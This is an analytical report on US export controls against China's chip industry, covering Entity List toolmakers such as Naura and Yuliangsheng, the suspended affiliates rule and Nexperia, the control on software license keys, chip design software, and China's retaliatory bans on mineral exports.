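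McGuire (2025) argued in testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the United States should list every affiliate of China's leading chipmakers and toolmakers, but that listing companies could never keep pace by itself. He called for countrywide restrictions on all equipment capable of advanced production. These would remove the need to identify each buyer, but would also stop sales to fabs that make only older chips, which BIS had tried to protect when it created 3B993.

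The suspension of the affiliates rule began on November 10, 2025, after trade talks with China, and was due to end on November 9, 2026. Just before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the suspension by two months. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) treated the extension as part of the truce between the two countries.

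China's response supports this reading. It extended its own suspension of measures against 11 US entities for two months from November 10, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026). The Chinese government said it was carrying out the two sides' September agreement. BIS did not mention such an agreement in its notice, but the two extensions end at almost the same time.

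Unless BIS acts again, the rule will apply from January 11, 2027, and suppliers will have to check who owns their Chinese customers before shipping. BIS has put off considering the public comments on the rule until a later rulemaking.

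## Chinese toolmakers and investors on the Entity List

Most of the 140 entities that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added to the Entity List in December 2024 make the machines, parts, materials and software that chip factories use, or belong to companies that do. BIS listed 110 of the entities as a single group, including Naura, China's largest toolmaker, on the sole ground that they help to develop or produce chips for military use. It published no evidence about the individual companies.

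### Why BIS listed toolmakers as well as fabs

If Naura can build an etching machine as good as Lam Research's, SMIC no longer needs Lam's, and banning its sale to SMIC achieves little. BIS therefore wanted to restrict what Naura can buy. Its existing rule on parts for Chinese tools covered only parts listed on the Commerce Control List, while an Entity List entry covers everything subject to the EAR.

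Another reason, according to CSIS, is that US allies had not imposed comparable controls on parts for Chinese toolmakers. Allied officials could use the list to identify companies for their own controls, but they were not obliged to act.

Toolmakers and fabs are also hard to separate, because toolmakers improve a new machine mainly by processing real wafers with it in a customer's factory. BIS listed seven companies, including Dongfang Jingyuan, for developing lithography technology jointly with advanced fabs. In 2022 it had listed the memory maker YMTC, and according to CSIS, one of the main reasons was that YMTC had spent years helping to develop Chinese alternatives to American tools.

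### The companies and their products

| Company | Main products | BIS's stated ground |
|---|---|---|
| Naura | Etching, deposition and cleaning machines | Chips for military use |
| Piotech | Machines that deposit thin films | Same |
| ACM Research (Shanghai) | Cleaning and plating machines, furnaces | Same |
| Hwa Tsing | Machines that polish the wafer flat between layers | Same |
| Kingsemi | Machines that apply and develop the light-sensitive coating | Same |
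| Skyverse | Inspection and measurement machines | Same |
| SiCarrier | Many types of tool, including deposition machines | Risk of contributing to Huawei's efforts |
| Shanghai Yuliangsheng | Lithography machines | Same |
| AccoTest and its Huafeng affiliates | Testers for chips | Risk of passing US goods to listed companies |

Together these companies cover most steps in making a chip. The group of 110 also includes suppliers of gases and other materials, and the chip-design software company Empyrean.

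BIS had to list subsidiaries separately, so Naura's name appears in nine of the new entries and Skyverse's in eleven, including one in Singapore.

BIS listed SiCarrier and Yuliangsheng together with five other toolmaking and optics companies and the fabs SwaySure, Pengxinxu and Si'En Qingdao. Yuliangsheng began as part of SiCarrier, which has close technical and business ties to Huawei, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*. Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier.

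### What a listing stops

In November 2024, an American company could generally sell Naura a simple vacuum valve without a license if the valve had no entry on the Commerce Control List. Since December 2, 2024, the company has needed a license for that sale, and BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial.

The listing restricts what Naura receives but not what it sells, so SMIC and a fab in Singapore can still buy its machines. But the Singaporean fab may need a US license to send a machine with American parts back to Naura for repair.

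None of the toolmakers in the table has a Footnote 5 mark. A Swiss valve with little US content therefore usually remains outside the EAR, and its maker can keep selling it to Naura. The mark mainly covers finished chipmaking tools, which toolmakers seldom need in quantity, but some of its codes also include parts specially designed for those tools. A Japanese power supply designed for etching machines might have come under US law if the toolmakers had the mark, since it almost certainly contains a chip made with American equipment. Leaving out the mark gave foreign suppliers of such parts an advantage over American ones.

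The listed ACM companies are unusual because their parent, ACM Research, is American. It is based in Fremont, California, but does most of its development and manufacturing in China through ACM Shanghai, and makes some subsystems in South Korea. BIS listed both the Shanghai and Korean subsidiaries, so the parent now needs a license to send them American parts. ACM Research said that nobody had notified the subsidiaries of any specific wrongdoing, and it expected the effect on its supplies to be "manageable" because it had other suppliers.

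BIS removed AMEC, one of China's leading makers of etching machines, from the Validated End-User program, which AMEC had asked to leave. It did not add AMEC to the Entity List, so suppliers can still sell the company an ordinary valve without a license. BIS did not explain why it treated AMEC and Naura differently. Ties to Huawei do not obviously explain the difference, because CSIS names both companies as reported members of Huawei's chip network.

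### The parts that Chinese toolmakers import

An etching machine works in a near-vacuum. Pumps remove air from the chamber, valves and flow controllers let in small, exact amounts of gas, and a radio-frequency power supply turns the gas into plasma. Control chips coordinate these parts, often many times a second. The main foreign suppliers are Edwards in Britain and Ebara in Japan for pumps, VAT in Switzerland for valves, and the American companies MKS and Advanced Energy for power supplies. Lithography machines also need a stable light source and extremely precise lenses.

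A toolmaker can't ship a $3 million machine without its $50,000 power supply. It can look for another supplier, but a different power supply may produce a slightly different plasma, which changes the shape of the etched features. The toolmaker then has to adjust the process, and the customer may have to test the machine again. Losing a part can therefore delay shipment by months even if a substitute exists.

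A listed company can delay these problems by stockpiling parts or buying them from a dealer willing to resell them. American chips are especially hard to keep from a listed company, because distributors sell them in huge numbers and a machine needs only a few. Large pumps that need regular servicing are easier to trace.

Naura's reports are consistent with this, though they do not prove that the listing caused its difficulties. In October 2026 the company warned that shortages of certain supplies were making some orders hard to deliver on time, according to *半导体设备企业三季报* (Zhang, 2026), a review of Chinese toolmakers' third-quarter results. High worldwide demand for chipmaking equipment could have caused such shortages even without export controls. Naura's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, also fell from 41.4% to 39.4%. The company blamed the rising cost of replacing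 and updating components, new products that customers were still testing, and discounts for large buyers.

AMEC's gross margin rose by 2.6 percentage points to 39.7% in the first half of 2026. This is consistent with the listing having raised Naura's costs, but comparing two companies with different products is a weak test.

### Sales after the listing

Naura kept growing, but more slowly each year. The annual figures come from Stock Analysis' *NAURA Technology Group Co., Ltd. (SHE:002371)*, and the 2026 figures come from Zhang.

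| Period | Revenue (billion yuan) | Growth | Research spending (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9.7 | 60% | 1.3 |
| 2022 | 14.7 | 52% | 1.8 |
| 2023 | 22.1 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 2024 | 30.1 | 36% | 3.7 |
| 2025 | 39.4 | 31% | 5.4 |
| January–September 2026 | 31.5 | 15% | – |

Growth usually slows as a company gets larger, and Naura added more revenue in 2025 (9.3 billion yuan) than in 2024 (8.0 billion). Its growth slowed more sharply in 2026, when revenue rose by 25% in the first half of the year but by only 1.3% in the third quarter.

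Naura also spent more to grow, with research spending up 47% in 2025 while net profit fell by 2%. DIGITIMES's *Naura's 1H25 profit rises 15% amid cash strain, Kingsemi takeover* reported that Naura's operations used 3.2 billion yuan more cash than they brought in during the first half of that year, ten times as much as a year earlier. Some of Naura's sales growth probably came from taking over Kingsemi, another listed toolmaker, rather than from selling more of its own machines.

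By a rough calculation, Naura's share of the mainland Chinese market for chipmaking equipment was at most about 11% in 2025. Its revenue that year was about $5.5 billion, while mainland China's spending on chipmaking equipment was $49.3 billion, according to a figure from the trade association SEMI cited by Zhang. The same calculation gives a limit of about 8% for 2024, when Chinese spending was at a similar level. Naura's actual share was lower in both years because some of its revenue comes from other products, but it very likely increased.

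The other listed toolmakers had mixed results:

- **Piotech** more than quadrupled its profit in the first nine months of 2026, but its revenue rose by less than 2% in the third quarter. Gains on its financial investments were 1.6 billion yuan higher than a year earlier, so the jump in profit says little about its machines.
- **ACM Shanghai** had unfilled orders of 17.1 billion yuan in late September 2026, up 88% in a year. Its profit fell by 15% over the first nine months, mainly because its investments gained less.
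- **Hwa Tsing** increased both revenue and profit quickly in the third quarter, and had reported in June that orders for its advanced models were growing significantly.
- **Skyverse** was still making a loss over the first nine months, of 95 million yuan, though a smaller one than at midyear.

Investors continued to back these companies after they were added to the Entity List. ACM Shanghai raised $623 million from a private share offering in September 2025, nine months after it was added, according to ACM Research (2026). In October 2026, E-Town, another toolmaker in the group of 110, announced a new factory costing 1.8 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China’s E-Town Reports Solid Third-Quarter Earnings, Unveils USD270 Million Gear Capacity Expansion* (2026).

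SiCarrier publishes much less. At the SEMICON China trade fair in March 2025, it announced a wide range of machines, including a deposition tool named after Alishan, a mountain in Taiwan. A press report reposted on SemiWiki quotes a source who was impressed that such a young company had built a large, experienced team. American toolmakers had been cutting staff in China because of the export controls, and this may have made it easier for SiCarrier to hire. There is little public evidence of how well its machines work, and a company can announce a machine long before a fab uses it in production.

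### The Yuliangsheng lithography machine

Lithography is the step in which China depends most on foreign machines. In September 2025 SMIC was testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng designed for 28-nanometer chips, according to *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool* (van Gerven, 2025). Most of the machine's parts were Chinese. With multipatterning, such a machine might also make 7-nanometer chips.

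In July 2026 The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started producing immersion lithography machines and planned to make about five that year and 20 in 2027. A Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna. Reuters' source said Aishengna had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's oldest major lithography company. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines.

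Eleanor Olcott and Zijing Wu of the Financial Times gave a different account in September, reporting that Yuliangsheng itself expected to produce 12 machines by the end of 2026, with Huawei coordinating the work and investing in suppliers. Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address, so the two reports may describe the same machines, and adding their figures of five and 12 could count machines twice.

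Olcott and Wu also found Yuliangsheng using projection lenses made by the German company Zeiss. Zeiss said it sells lithography optics only to ASML, but industry insiders thought Yuliangsheng could have bought lenses second-hand in China. Yuliangsheng's listing may not stop such purchases, because a German lens resold inside China is not necessarily subject to the EAR. However, used lenses are a poor basis for making 20 machines a year.

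Huawei's investment arm has put money into Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which makes precision optics, and RSLaser, which makes light sources. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) reports that fabs were testing the Yuliangsheng machine on chips simpler than the AI processors it was eventually meant to make. SMIC and other fabs had bought some of the machines but still relied on ASML's for production.

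Analysts at JP Morgan Chase pointed out in July that a fab needs a machine that aligns layers accurately, works quickly and runs for months with few stops. In September, UBS put Chinese lithography at roughly ASML's 2004 level. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, used ASML's history to argue that forecasts should take the mid-2030s as their starting estimate for commercial-scale Chinese immersion machines. They added that state support and the chance to learn from ASML could bring the date forward.

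In November 2026, SMEE claimed that Chinese suppliers provided more than 90% of the key components in its machines for making chips on wafers, and that the machines were moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Even if the claim is correct, the remaining components matter a great deal if they include the lens or the light source.

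### Whether the listings sped up Chinese toolmaking

Critics often argue that export controls help the companies they are meant to hold back. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told the Financial Times that Chinese lithography suppliers could improve "much faster than expected" if restrictions push Chinese fabs to work with them. This argument applies to the December 2024 listings only if Chinese fabs moved orders to local toolmakers, the local tools improved, and neither would have happened without the listings.

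Some demand moved to Chinese tools. Naura's sales grew by almost a third in a year when total Chinese spending on equipment hardly changed, and Zhang reports that SEMI's analysts see Chinese fabs deliberately buying a larger share of their tools from domestic suppliers. But restricted fabs also bought more from toolmakers outside the United States, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*. CXMT and YMTC also reportedly stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion.

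The toolmaker listings are unlikely to have caused the shift. Listing Naura makes it harder for Naura to buy parts, but does not stop any fab from buying Lam's machines; the restrictions on the fabs do that. If the toolmaker listings increased demand for anything, it was for Chinese parts such as valves, pumps and power supplies.

Chinese tools probably did improve, at least in etching, deposition and polishing, and this is the strongest part of Lin's argument. Industry sources had told CSIS by late 2024 that Chinese companies were making more progress in etching and deposition than in lithography. Hwa Tsing's orders for advanced models suggest that fabs now trust its machines with harder work. A fab that cannot import a machine also has more reason to accept a local one that ruins some wafers at first, and the toolmaker learns from those failures.

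Chinese toolmakers might have expanded even without the listings. Naura grew faster before its listing than after it, and its research spending rose by 49% in 2024, slightly more than in 2025. The Chinese government was already paying for much of the effort. Before the listings, two state-owned shareholders set up Aishengna in August 2023 with a registered capital of 7 billion yuan, and the third phase of China's national chip fund began in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan.

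State support is easy to underestimate from a toolmaker's accounts. Quartr's *NAURA Technology Group (002371) H2 2025 earnings summary* puts Naura's one-off gains in 2025, mostly subsidies and sales of assets, at 186 million yuan, about 3% of its net profit. But the state also helps finance some of the fabs that buy from Naura, so the company receives public money through ordinary sales too.

The sales figures are limited as evidence for either side because they lag orders. Piotech usually delivers a machine three to six months after an order, and customers in the industry typically take another three to 24 months to approve one before the toolmaker can count the revenue. A machine ordered in November 2024 could therefore appear in the accounts at any time from May 2025 to May 2027. Much of Naura's growth in 2025 must have come from orders placed before the listing. The 88% rise in ACM Shanghai's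 unfilled orders is more recent and appears to support the critics, but part of it may reflect demand for AI chips, which also raised worldwide shipments of chipmaking equipment by 23% in the second quarter of 2026.

The United States had restricted Huawei since 2019 and SMIC since 2020, so earlier controls may have contributed to Chinese toolmakers' growth before December 2024. Fear of further restrictions gave Chinese fabs and officials good reason to support local toolmakers. American controls as a whole have therefore probably sped up Chinese toolmaking, while the December 2024 listings added little to that push and made some parts harder to get. CSIS instead concludes from this history that long delays between announcing and applying controls gave Chinese companies time to stockpile foreign equipment, which made replacing it easier.

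### Investors who bought foreign chip companies

BIS listed two Chinese investment firms, JAC Capital and Wise Road Capital, and the Chinese electronics manufacturer Wingtech over their foreign acquisitions. It accused them of helping the Chinese government acquire companies with sensitive chipmaking capability and move them to China. BIS considered that capability critical to the defense industries of the United States and its allies.

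JAC Capital and Wise Road bought Nexperia from the Dutch chipmaker NXP in 2017 for $2.75 billion, and Wingtech took control of it in 2019. Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes simple but essential chips, such as diodes and transistors, for cars and other products. Governments had already opposed other purchases by these companies. Wise Road gave up its bid for the South Korean chipmaker Magnachip in 2021 after US officials objected. In 2022 the British government ordered Nexperia to sell most of a chip factory in Wales that it had bought the year before.

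Investment firms buy companies, so a license requirement for goods has little effect on them. It matters much more to manufacturers such as Wingtech, which need a steady supply of components. Within a month of being added to the Entity List, Wingtech announced plans to sell most of its phone and laptop assembly business to Luxshare, another Chinese manufacturer. The affiliates rule would make the requirement matter to investors too, by extending it to the companies they own.

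### How Wingtech's listing affected Nexperia

BIS did not list Nexperia itself, so Nexperia could still buy American goods in early 2025. But Dutch officials knew that the United States was considering an affiliates rule, which would cover Nexperia because Wingtech owned it. Documents that an Amsterdam court later published show that US officials indicated to the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia would probably have to replace its chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, to get an exemption.

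BIS released the affiliates rule on September 29, 2025. The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used the 1952 Goods Availability Act to take the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions, but he did not take ownership of the company. The government cited serious failings in Nexperia's management and a risk that production and know-how would leave Europe.

In early October the court suspended Zhang at the request of other Nexperia executives and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management. The executives accused Zhang of making Nexperia order more wafers than it needed from a Chinese factory that Zhang owned. China meanwhile blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package most of its chips, and carmakers in several countries ran short of chips.

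The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure. The timing and the June conversations strongly suggest that the coming US rule played a part. But the complaints about Zhang were a separate reason to intervene, and the court examined them on their own merits. The Dutch concern about moving technology to China also resembled BIS's stated reason for listing Wingtech.

Karremans suspended the order on November 19, 2025, after talks with China, but the court's measures stayed in place. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation of Nexperia's management and kept Zhang suspended. By then, Nexperia's European and Chinese operations had largely stopped working as one company. The Dutch side had halted wafer shipments to its Chinese packaging plant, which had begun to look for wafers elsewhere.

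BIS's suspension of the affiliates rule has so far protected Nexperia from the consequences of Wingtech's listing. If the suspension ends in January 2027 and Wingtech still owns at least half of Nexperia, suppliers will need a US license to send Nexperia anything subject to the EAR, unless BIS exempts the company. The court's measures would not necessarily prevent this, because they took away Wingtech's control of its Nexperia shares but not its ownership.

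## Software keys and chip design software

When BIS adds a Chinese company to the Entity List, the American programs on the company's computers keep running, but many stop after a year or a few years unless the supplier sends a new software key. In December 2024 BIS wrote into the EAR that a supplier needs a license for the key whenever it would need one for the program.

A software key, or license key, is a code or small file that lets a customer start or keep using software or a machine that the supplier has already delivered. The law firm Akin's *BIS Announces New Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Controls* (2024) describes the product as "locked" until the customer has the key. Suppliers of chip design software mostly sell fixed-term licenses, and the program checks for a valid key when it starts. When the term ends, the customer pays for another key, often without installing anything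 new.

### How the rule works

Under § 734.19(b) of the EAR, a key has the same classification as the software it unlocks. If it unlocks hardware, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives it the corresponding software code. For example, the key to a machine in 5A992, a code for common encryption products, falls under 5D992. BIS describes this approach in its explanation, but the legal text literally gives the key the hardware's own code. The difference should rarely matter, because the text also requires the same level of authorization for the key as for the hardware.

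Three cases show how this works:

Suppose a Chinese chip designer bought an American design program with a one-year key in January 2024, when the supplier needed no license. BIS listed the designer on December 2, 2024, so the supplier needs a license to send the next key in January 2025. If BIS refuses, the program stops working when the old key expires, even though the designer bought it legally.

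**A key covered by an export license.** Suppose BIS instead grants the supplier a four-year license to export the program to the listed designer. The supplier can send renewal keys during those four years without applying again, unless the license excludes keys or requires separate permission for them. The key provision doesn't extend the license to upgrades. BIS left unclear whether the supplier could send a three-year key on the last day of the license.

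An unlisted designer that already uses a program for ordinary chips may want a key to unlock a dormant module for designing multi-chip packages. Section 734.19(b) does not apply to this key. BIS's older policies, which vary by category of goods, still do. Unlocking the module can change the classification of the whole program, and software for multi-chip packages now needs a license for any buyer in China. The supplier therefore has to classify the program again before it sends the key.

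The provision covers every kind of software under BIS's jurisdiction, not just software for chips. Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Export Controls on Software License Keys* describes it as particularly important for Russia and Belarus, where suppliers need licenses for many types of software, including some with no specific entry on the control list.

### Did BIS clarify the law or change it?

BIS called the software key provision a clarification of existing rules. If it was, an American supplier that sent SMIC a renewal key without a license in 2023 may have broken the law, because SMIC had been on the Entity List since 2020. The supplier would have a much better defense if the provision changed the law.

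The earlier text supports the view that this was a change. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.19 Transfer of access information* (2016) covered only "access information", such as a password or a decryption key that makes encrypted software readable. The bureau acknowledged in December 2024 that the old text had not dealt with other license keys. The old text also required a license only if the sender knew that the transfer would release controlled technology or software without permission, and a renewal key usually releases nothing new because the customer already has the program. The new paragraph does not require such knowledge.

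BIS has a better argument when the customer is on the Entity List. Even ordinary items then generally need a license, so a key that is a small program arguably needed one all along. The argument is weaker for a key that is only a string of characters, because the EAR define software as a collection of programs.

For unlisted buyers, the provision looks more like a change, because no earlier text in § 734.19 gave a key the same classification as the product it unlocks. BIS nevertheless made it binding on the day it released the rule, with no exception for renewals that suppliers had already promised.

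BIS asked the public whether it had described the treatment of keys effectively, whether it should cover other ways of controlling access to software, and how the provision fits with the treatment of dormant features. The US-China Business Council (2025) addressed none of these questions in its comment, although it proposed a detailed rewording of one entry on design software. Its silence is weak evidence that its members found the provision acceptable. Law firms mostly called the provision a clarification, as BIS had. Barnes & Thornburg did too, but advised companies to check that their compliance programs covered keys as well as the software itself, which suggests that some programs had not.

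### What a control on keys can't stop

The provision applies to keys that a supplier sends after a license requirement takes effect. It does not affect perpetual licenses, which let customers use a program indefinitely without another key. A customer who received a three-year key in November 2024 can also keep using the program until November 2027, unless the supplier can disable it some other way. A company that expects BIS to list it therefore has a reason to buy the longest license term it can.

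Illegal copies also limit the controls. A user who has removed the check for a key doesn't need the supplier, and US officials can do little about a copy running inside a Chinese company.

Old copies of chip design software become less useful over time. Chip factories give designers files that describe their manufacturing processes, and a new process may need a newer version of the software. A company on the Entity List with a perpetual software license can keep designing for the processes its copy supports, but its American supplier needs an export license to send it updates or corrections. The control is therefore strongest against a company that rents its software by the year and wants to move to a new process.

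### Software for packages of several chips

BIS also put more design software on the control list and divided it in the same way as the chipmaking tools:

| Software | Entry | Buyers in China for which the entry itself requires a license |
|---|---|---|
| Designs packages that combine several chips | 3D992.b | All |
| Designs chips for multipatterning | 3D993.b | Companies with a Footnote 5 mark |
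| Prepares patterns for DUV masks (computational lithography) | 3D993.c | Companies with a Footnote 5 mark |
| Raises a DUV machine's hourly output by more than 1% | 3D993.d | Companies with a Footnote 5 mark |

Huawei's Ascend 910C AI processor combines two processor dies with eight memory stacks. The designer has to decide where each piece goes, which is called floor planning, and check that the pieces work together. Thousands of closely spaced connections can weaken or disturb one another's signals, and a chip that works alone may fail in the package. Entry 3D992.b covers software designed for joining several dies if it does floor planning and can design or simulate the dies and the package together.

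BIS explained that it meant software for complex three-dimensional layouts and advanced simulation of signal problems, but the entry itself contains neither condition. It sets no minimum number of dies or connections, so it could cover a program for a simple two-chip package as well as one for AI processors.

The US-China Business Council called the entry "overly broad". It feared that the entry could cover ordinary computer-aided design programs and general-purpose solvers for consumer electronics, and asked BIS to limit it to "specially designed" software. Under the EAR, a "specially designed" item is roughly one with features peculiarly responsible for the controlled function, subject to a list of exclusions. According to the Council, BIS had meant to use the term in neighboring entries for consistency.

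The objection is probably overstated for general-purpose solvers, because the entry already requires that the software be designed for integrating several dies. It is stronger for software made for packaging, because laptop processors also combine several dies and their designers may use the same programs as the designers of AI processors. The Council's wording might not exempt those programs either. A limit on the number or density of connections would separate the two uses better, as limits do in the entries for machines.

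### How software helps older machines make advanced chips

In multipatterning, a fab takes a pattern too fine for one exposure and splits it among several masks, the stencils through which the machine shines light. A DUV immersion machine can print lines as close as about 72 nanometers apart. Two masks are therefore enough for lines every 40 nanometers, because the lines on each mask are 80 nanometers apart. For lines every 30 nanometers, two masks would leave a spacing of only 60, so the fab needs three.

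Real layouts are harder to divide than parallel lines. If three contact holes form a triangle and no two are far enough apart to share a mask, two masks aren't enough. The software has to find such conflicts among billions of shapes, then move a hole or use a third mask. It also has to allow for misalignment. If the second mask lands 2 nanometers to the right, every line it prints is closer to one neighbor and farther from the other, which changes how fast signals travel. Entry 3D993.b covers chip design software made or modified for this work.

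Light blurs as it passes through a very fine pattern, so a square corner prints round and a line comes out too short. Computational lithography software, listed in 3D993.c, predicts these errors and draws a distorted mask that prints the intended shape. The most demanding version, inverse lithography, starts from the shape wanted on the wafer and calculates backward to the mask. Computational lithography software can also find "hotspots", places where the pattern is likely to fail.

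BIS had previously controlled this software only for extreme ultraviolet machines, which China can't buy. It then found that uncontrolled software could let deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print features smaller than 40 nanometers, close to the theoretical limit of about 36 nanometers for an immersion machine. The software can also help divide patterns for multipatterning. A fab that already owns DUV machines could therefore make chips with finer features without importing another machine.

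Entry 3D993.d applies the 1% test for lithography accessories to software. BIS added it because a supplier might otherwise have used software to make improvements that the rules barred it from making with parts. The entry may also cover some upgrades that a supplier unlocks in an installed machine. The provision on keys does not cover dormant features, but software that makes the machine more than 1% faster can need a license under 3D993.d.

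These controls have a gap abroad because the two new foreign direct product rules and their zero de minimis thresholds cover machines and parts but not software. If a Dutch company writes a program for its own DUV machines and uses little American code, the program generally remains outside the EAR, even when the buyer is SMIC. The gap is smaller for chip design software because the leading suppliers do much of their development in the United States.

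### Design software for advanced chips made in China

An unlisted Chinese designer can buy the programs in 3D993 without a license under that entry. BIS therefore added § 744.23(a)(2)(iii), which requires a license for any chip design software subject to the EAR if the supplier knows that the customer will use it to design an advanced-node chip for production in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The provision also covers related technology, as well as technology computer-aided design programs, which simulate the physics of transistors and manufacturing steps.

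An American supplier needs a license to provide even the simplest design program to a designer in Shenzhen working on a 7-nanometer processor that SMIC will make. This provision does not apply if TSMC will make the processor in Taiwan, though other controls may stop TSMC from producing it. It also does not apply if SMIC will make the designer's next product on a 28-nanometer process with flat transistors. The designer's location makes no difference, so the supplier would also need a license if the designer were a company in Singapore that planned to use SMIC's 7-nanometer process.

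BIS called this a clarification too. The older paragraphs already restricted supplies for developing or producing chips at advanced Chinese fabs, but chip designers usually work elsewhere. The new paragraph rules out the argument that the restrictions don't apply to a design office because it is not a fab.

Suppliers can often tell which factory a customer plans to use, because the customer needs that factory's process files and may ask for help with them. A request for help with SMIC's 7-nanometer files would be strong evidence that the customer plans to make chips there. But a customer can buy a program for a 28-nanometer chip and later use it for a 7-nanometer one without asking for help. The supplier can check again when the customer wants to renew the key, and if it has learned about the new design by then, it needs an export license to provide the key.

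### Empyrean and the American suppliers

Chinese chip designers depend heavily on software from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence and from the US-based design software business of the German company Siemens. In May 2025 BIS told all three that they needed licenses to sell chip design software to customers in China, and in early July it withdrew the requirement as part of a trade deal. For about six weeks, the requirement covered even ordinary design software for companies not on the Entity List, far beyond the buyers and uses that BIS had chosen in December 2024.

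Empyrean, based in Beijing, is China's main domestic supplier of chip design software. Its programs are strongest for analog chips and display panels, and cover less of the work of designing a large digital processor. BIS added Empyrean to the Entity List in December 2024, in the same group of 110 companies as Naura.

As with the toolmakers, the listing restricts what Empyrean can receive but leaves it free to sell its products. American suppliers need a license to send it computers, rival design programs or the keys to programs it already has. The listing also complicates support for American customers. If a chip designer in Texas finds a fault in an Empyrean program, it may need a license to send Empyrean the unpublished design file that triggered the fault, because the file can count as American technology.

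Empyrean probably loses less from the controls than a toolmaker such as Naura does. Naura needs imported parts for each machine it builds, while Empyrean can copy a finished program as often as it likes. Empyrean mainly needs skilled programmers, computers, and process files from the factories that will make its customers' chips. SMIC can supply its own files without a US license if they contain no technology subject to the EAR.

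BIS has a little more influence over US persons who work at Chinese chip design software firms. In December 2024 it extended its restrictions on US persons to software that matches 3D992, even if the software is foreign and outside the EAR. An American engineer at Empyrean would therefore need a license to help deliver or service a Chinese-made program for multi-chip packages in China.

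## How China retaliated

China responded to the December 2024 package within a day. Within a week it had banned exports of several minerals to the United States, Chinese industry associations had advised against buying American chips, and China's market regulator had opened an investigation of Nvidia.

### The first week

The Ministry of Commerce acted on December 3, as CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) shows in translation. The notice has three main provisions:

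1. Nobody may export Chinese dual-use items to US military users or for military uses.
2. "In principle", nobody may export dual-use gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials (such as synthetic diamond) to the United States. For graphite, officials check the end user and end use more strictly.
3. Anyone in any country who breaks these rules by passing Chinese-made items to an American person or organization is liable under Chinese law.

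The notice took effect immediately, while BIS had given exporters four weeks to comply with most of its new controls.

On the same day, four associations representing China's internet, car, semiconductor and telecommunications companies called American chips unsafe or unreliable. They urged their members to buy them cautiously and to consider other suppliers, including foreign companies that make chips in China. The US Semiconductor Industry Association rejected the claim about safety. The Chinese statements had no legal force, but their similarity and timing suggest that they were coordinated.

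On December 9, the State Administration for Market Regulation announced that it was investigating Nvidia. It suspected the company of violating China's antitrust law and the conditions under which the agency had approved Nvidia's purchase of the Israeli networking company Mellanox in 2020.

### What the minerals are for

AI processors consist mostly of silicon, so the mineral ban threatened other products more directly. Gallium goes into gallium arsenide and gallium nitride, which handle high frequencies or high power better than silicon. Manufacturers use them in radar, phone amplifiers, lasers and LEDs. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), a US Geological Survey (USGS) summary, reports that they have no effective substitute in many military uses. *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026), from the same series, lists optical fiber as the largest American use of germanium, followed by infrared lenses.

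| Material | Main uses | US dependence around the time of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Radar, communications chips, lasers, LEDs | All primary gallium imported; 19% of imported metal came from China |
| Germanium | Optical fiber, infrared lenses, satellite solar cells | More than half imported; 23% of imports came from China |
| Antimony | Flame retardants, lead-acid batteries, ammunition | Mostly imported; more than half of imported metal and oxide came from China |
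| Natural graphite | Batteries, steelmaking | All imported; nearly half came from China |

The gallium and germanium shares cover 2020 to 2023 and come from the USGS's *Gallium* (2025) and *Germanium* (2025). The graphite figures come from the USGS's 2026 data, as reported in *US mineral supply chains remain exposed to China chokehold*.

The United States depended on Chinese gallium more than the 19% figure suggests. Most of the imported metal came from Japan, Germany and Canada, but China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, the unrefined metal that other suppliers purify. Germany stopped producing primary gallium in 2016. Refiners in Germany and Canada therefore usually have to start with Chinese metal or scrap.

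### Prices and imports during the ban

The ban lasted from December 3, 2024 to November 9, 2025, so the figures for 2025 cover almost nothing but the ban. Schnebele and Tolcin give these estimates:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US imports of gallium metal (kg) | 11,400 | 11,000 | 25,000 |
| US imports of gallium arsenide wafers (kg) | 163,000 | 152,000 | 110,000 |
| US gallium consumption (kg) | 17,800 | 18,700 | 19,000 |
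| Average value of imported gallium metal ($/kg) | 365 | 439 | 580 |
| US imports of germanium metal (kg) | 22,000 | 21,000 | 7,000 |
| US imports of germanium in dioxide (kg) | 14,000 | 11,000 | 17,000 |
| European price of germanium metal ($/kg) | 1,392 | 1,991 | 4,100 |

American companies got all the gallium they needed. *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals* (Kumar and Kotasthane, 2026) argues that they did so by importing more metal and making more of their own wafers, and concludes that China raised prices but gained no lasting leverage.

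The higher price of gallium metal also added little to import costs. The 25,000 kilograms imported in 2025 cost $14.5 million, and would have cost about $11 million at the 2024 price. Part of the difference may reflect purer metal, since the average price covers all grades.

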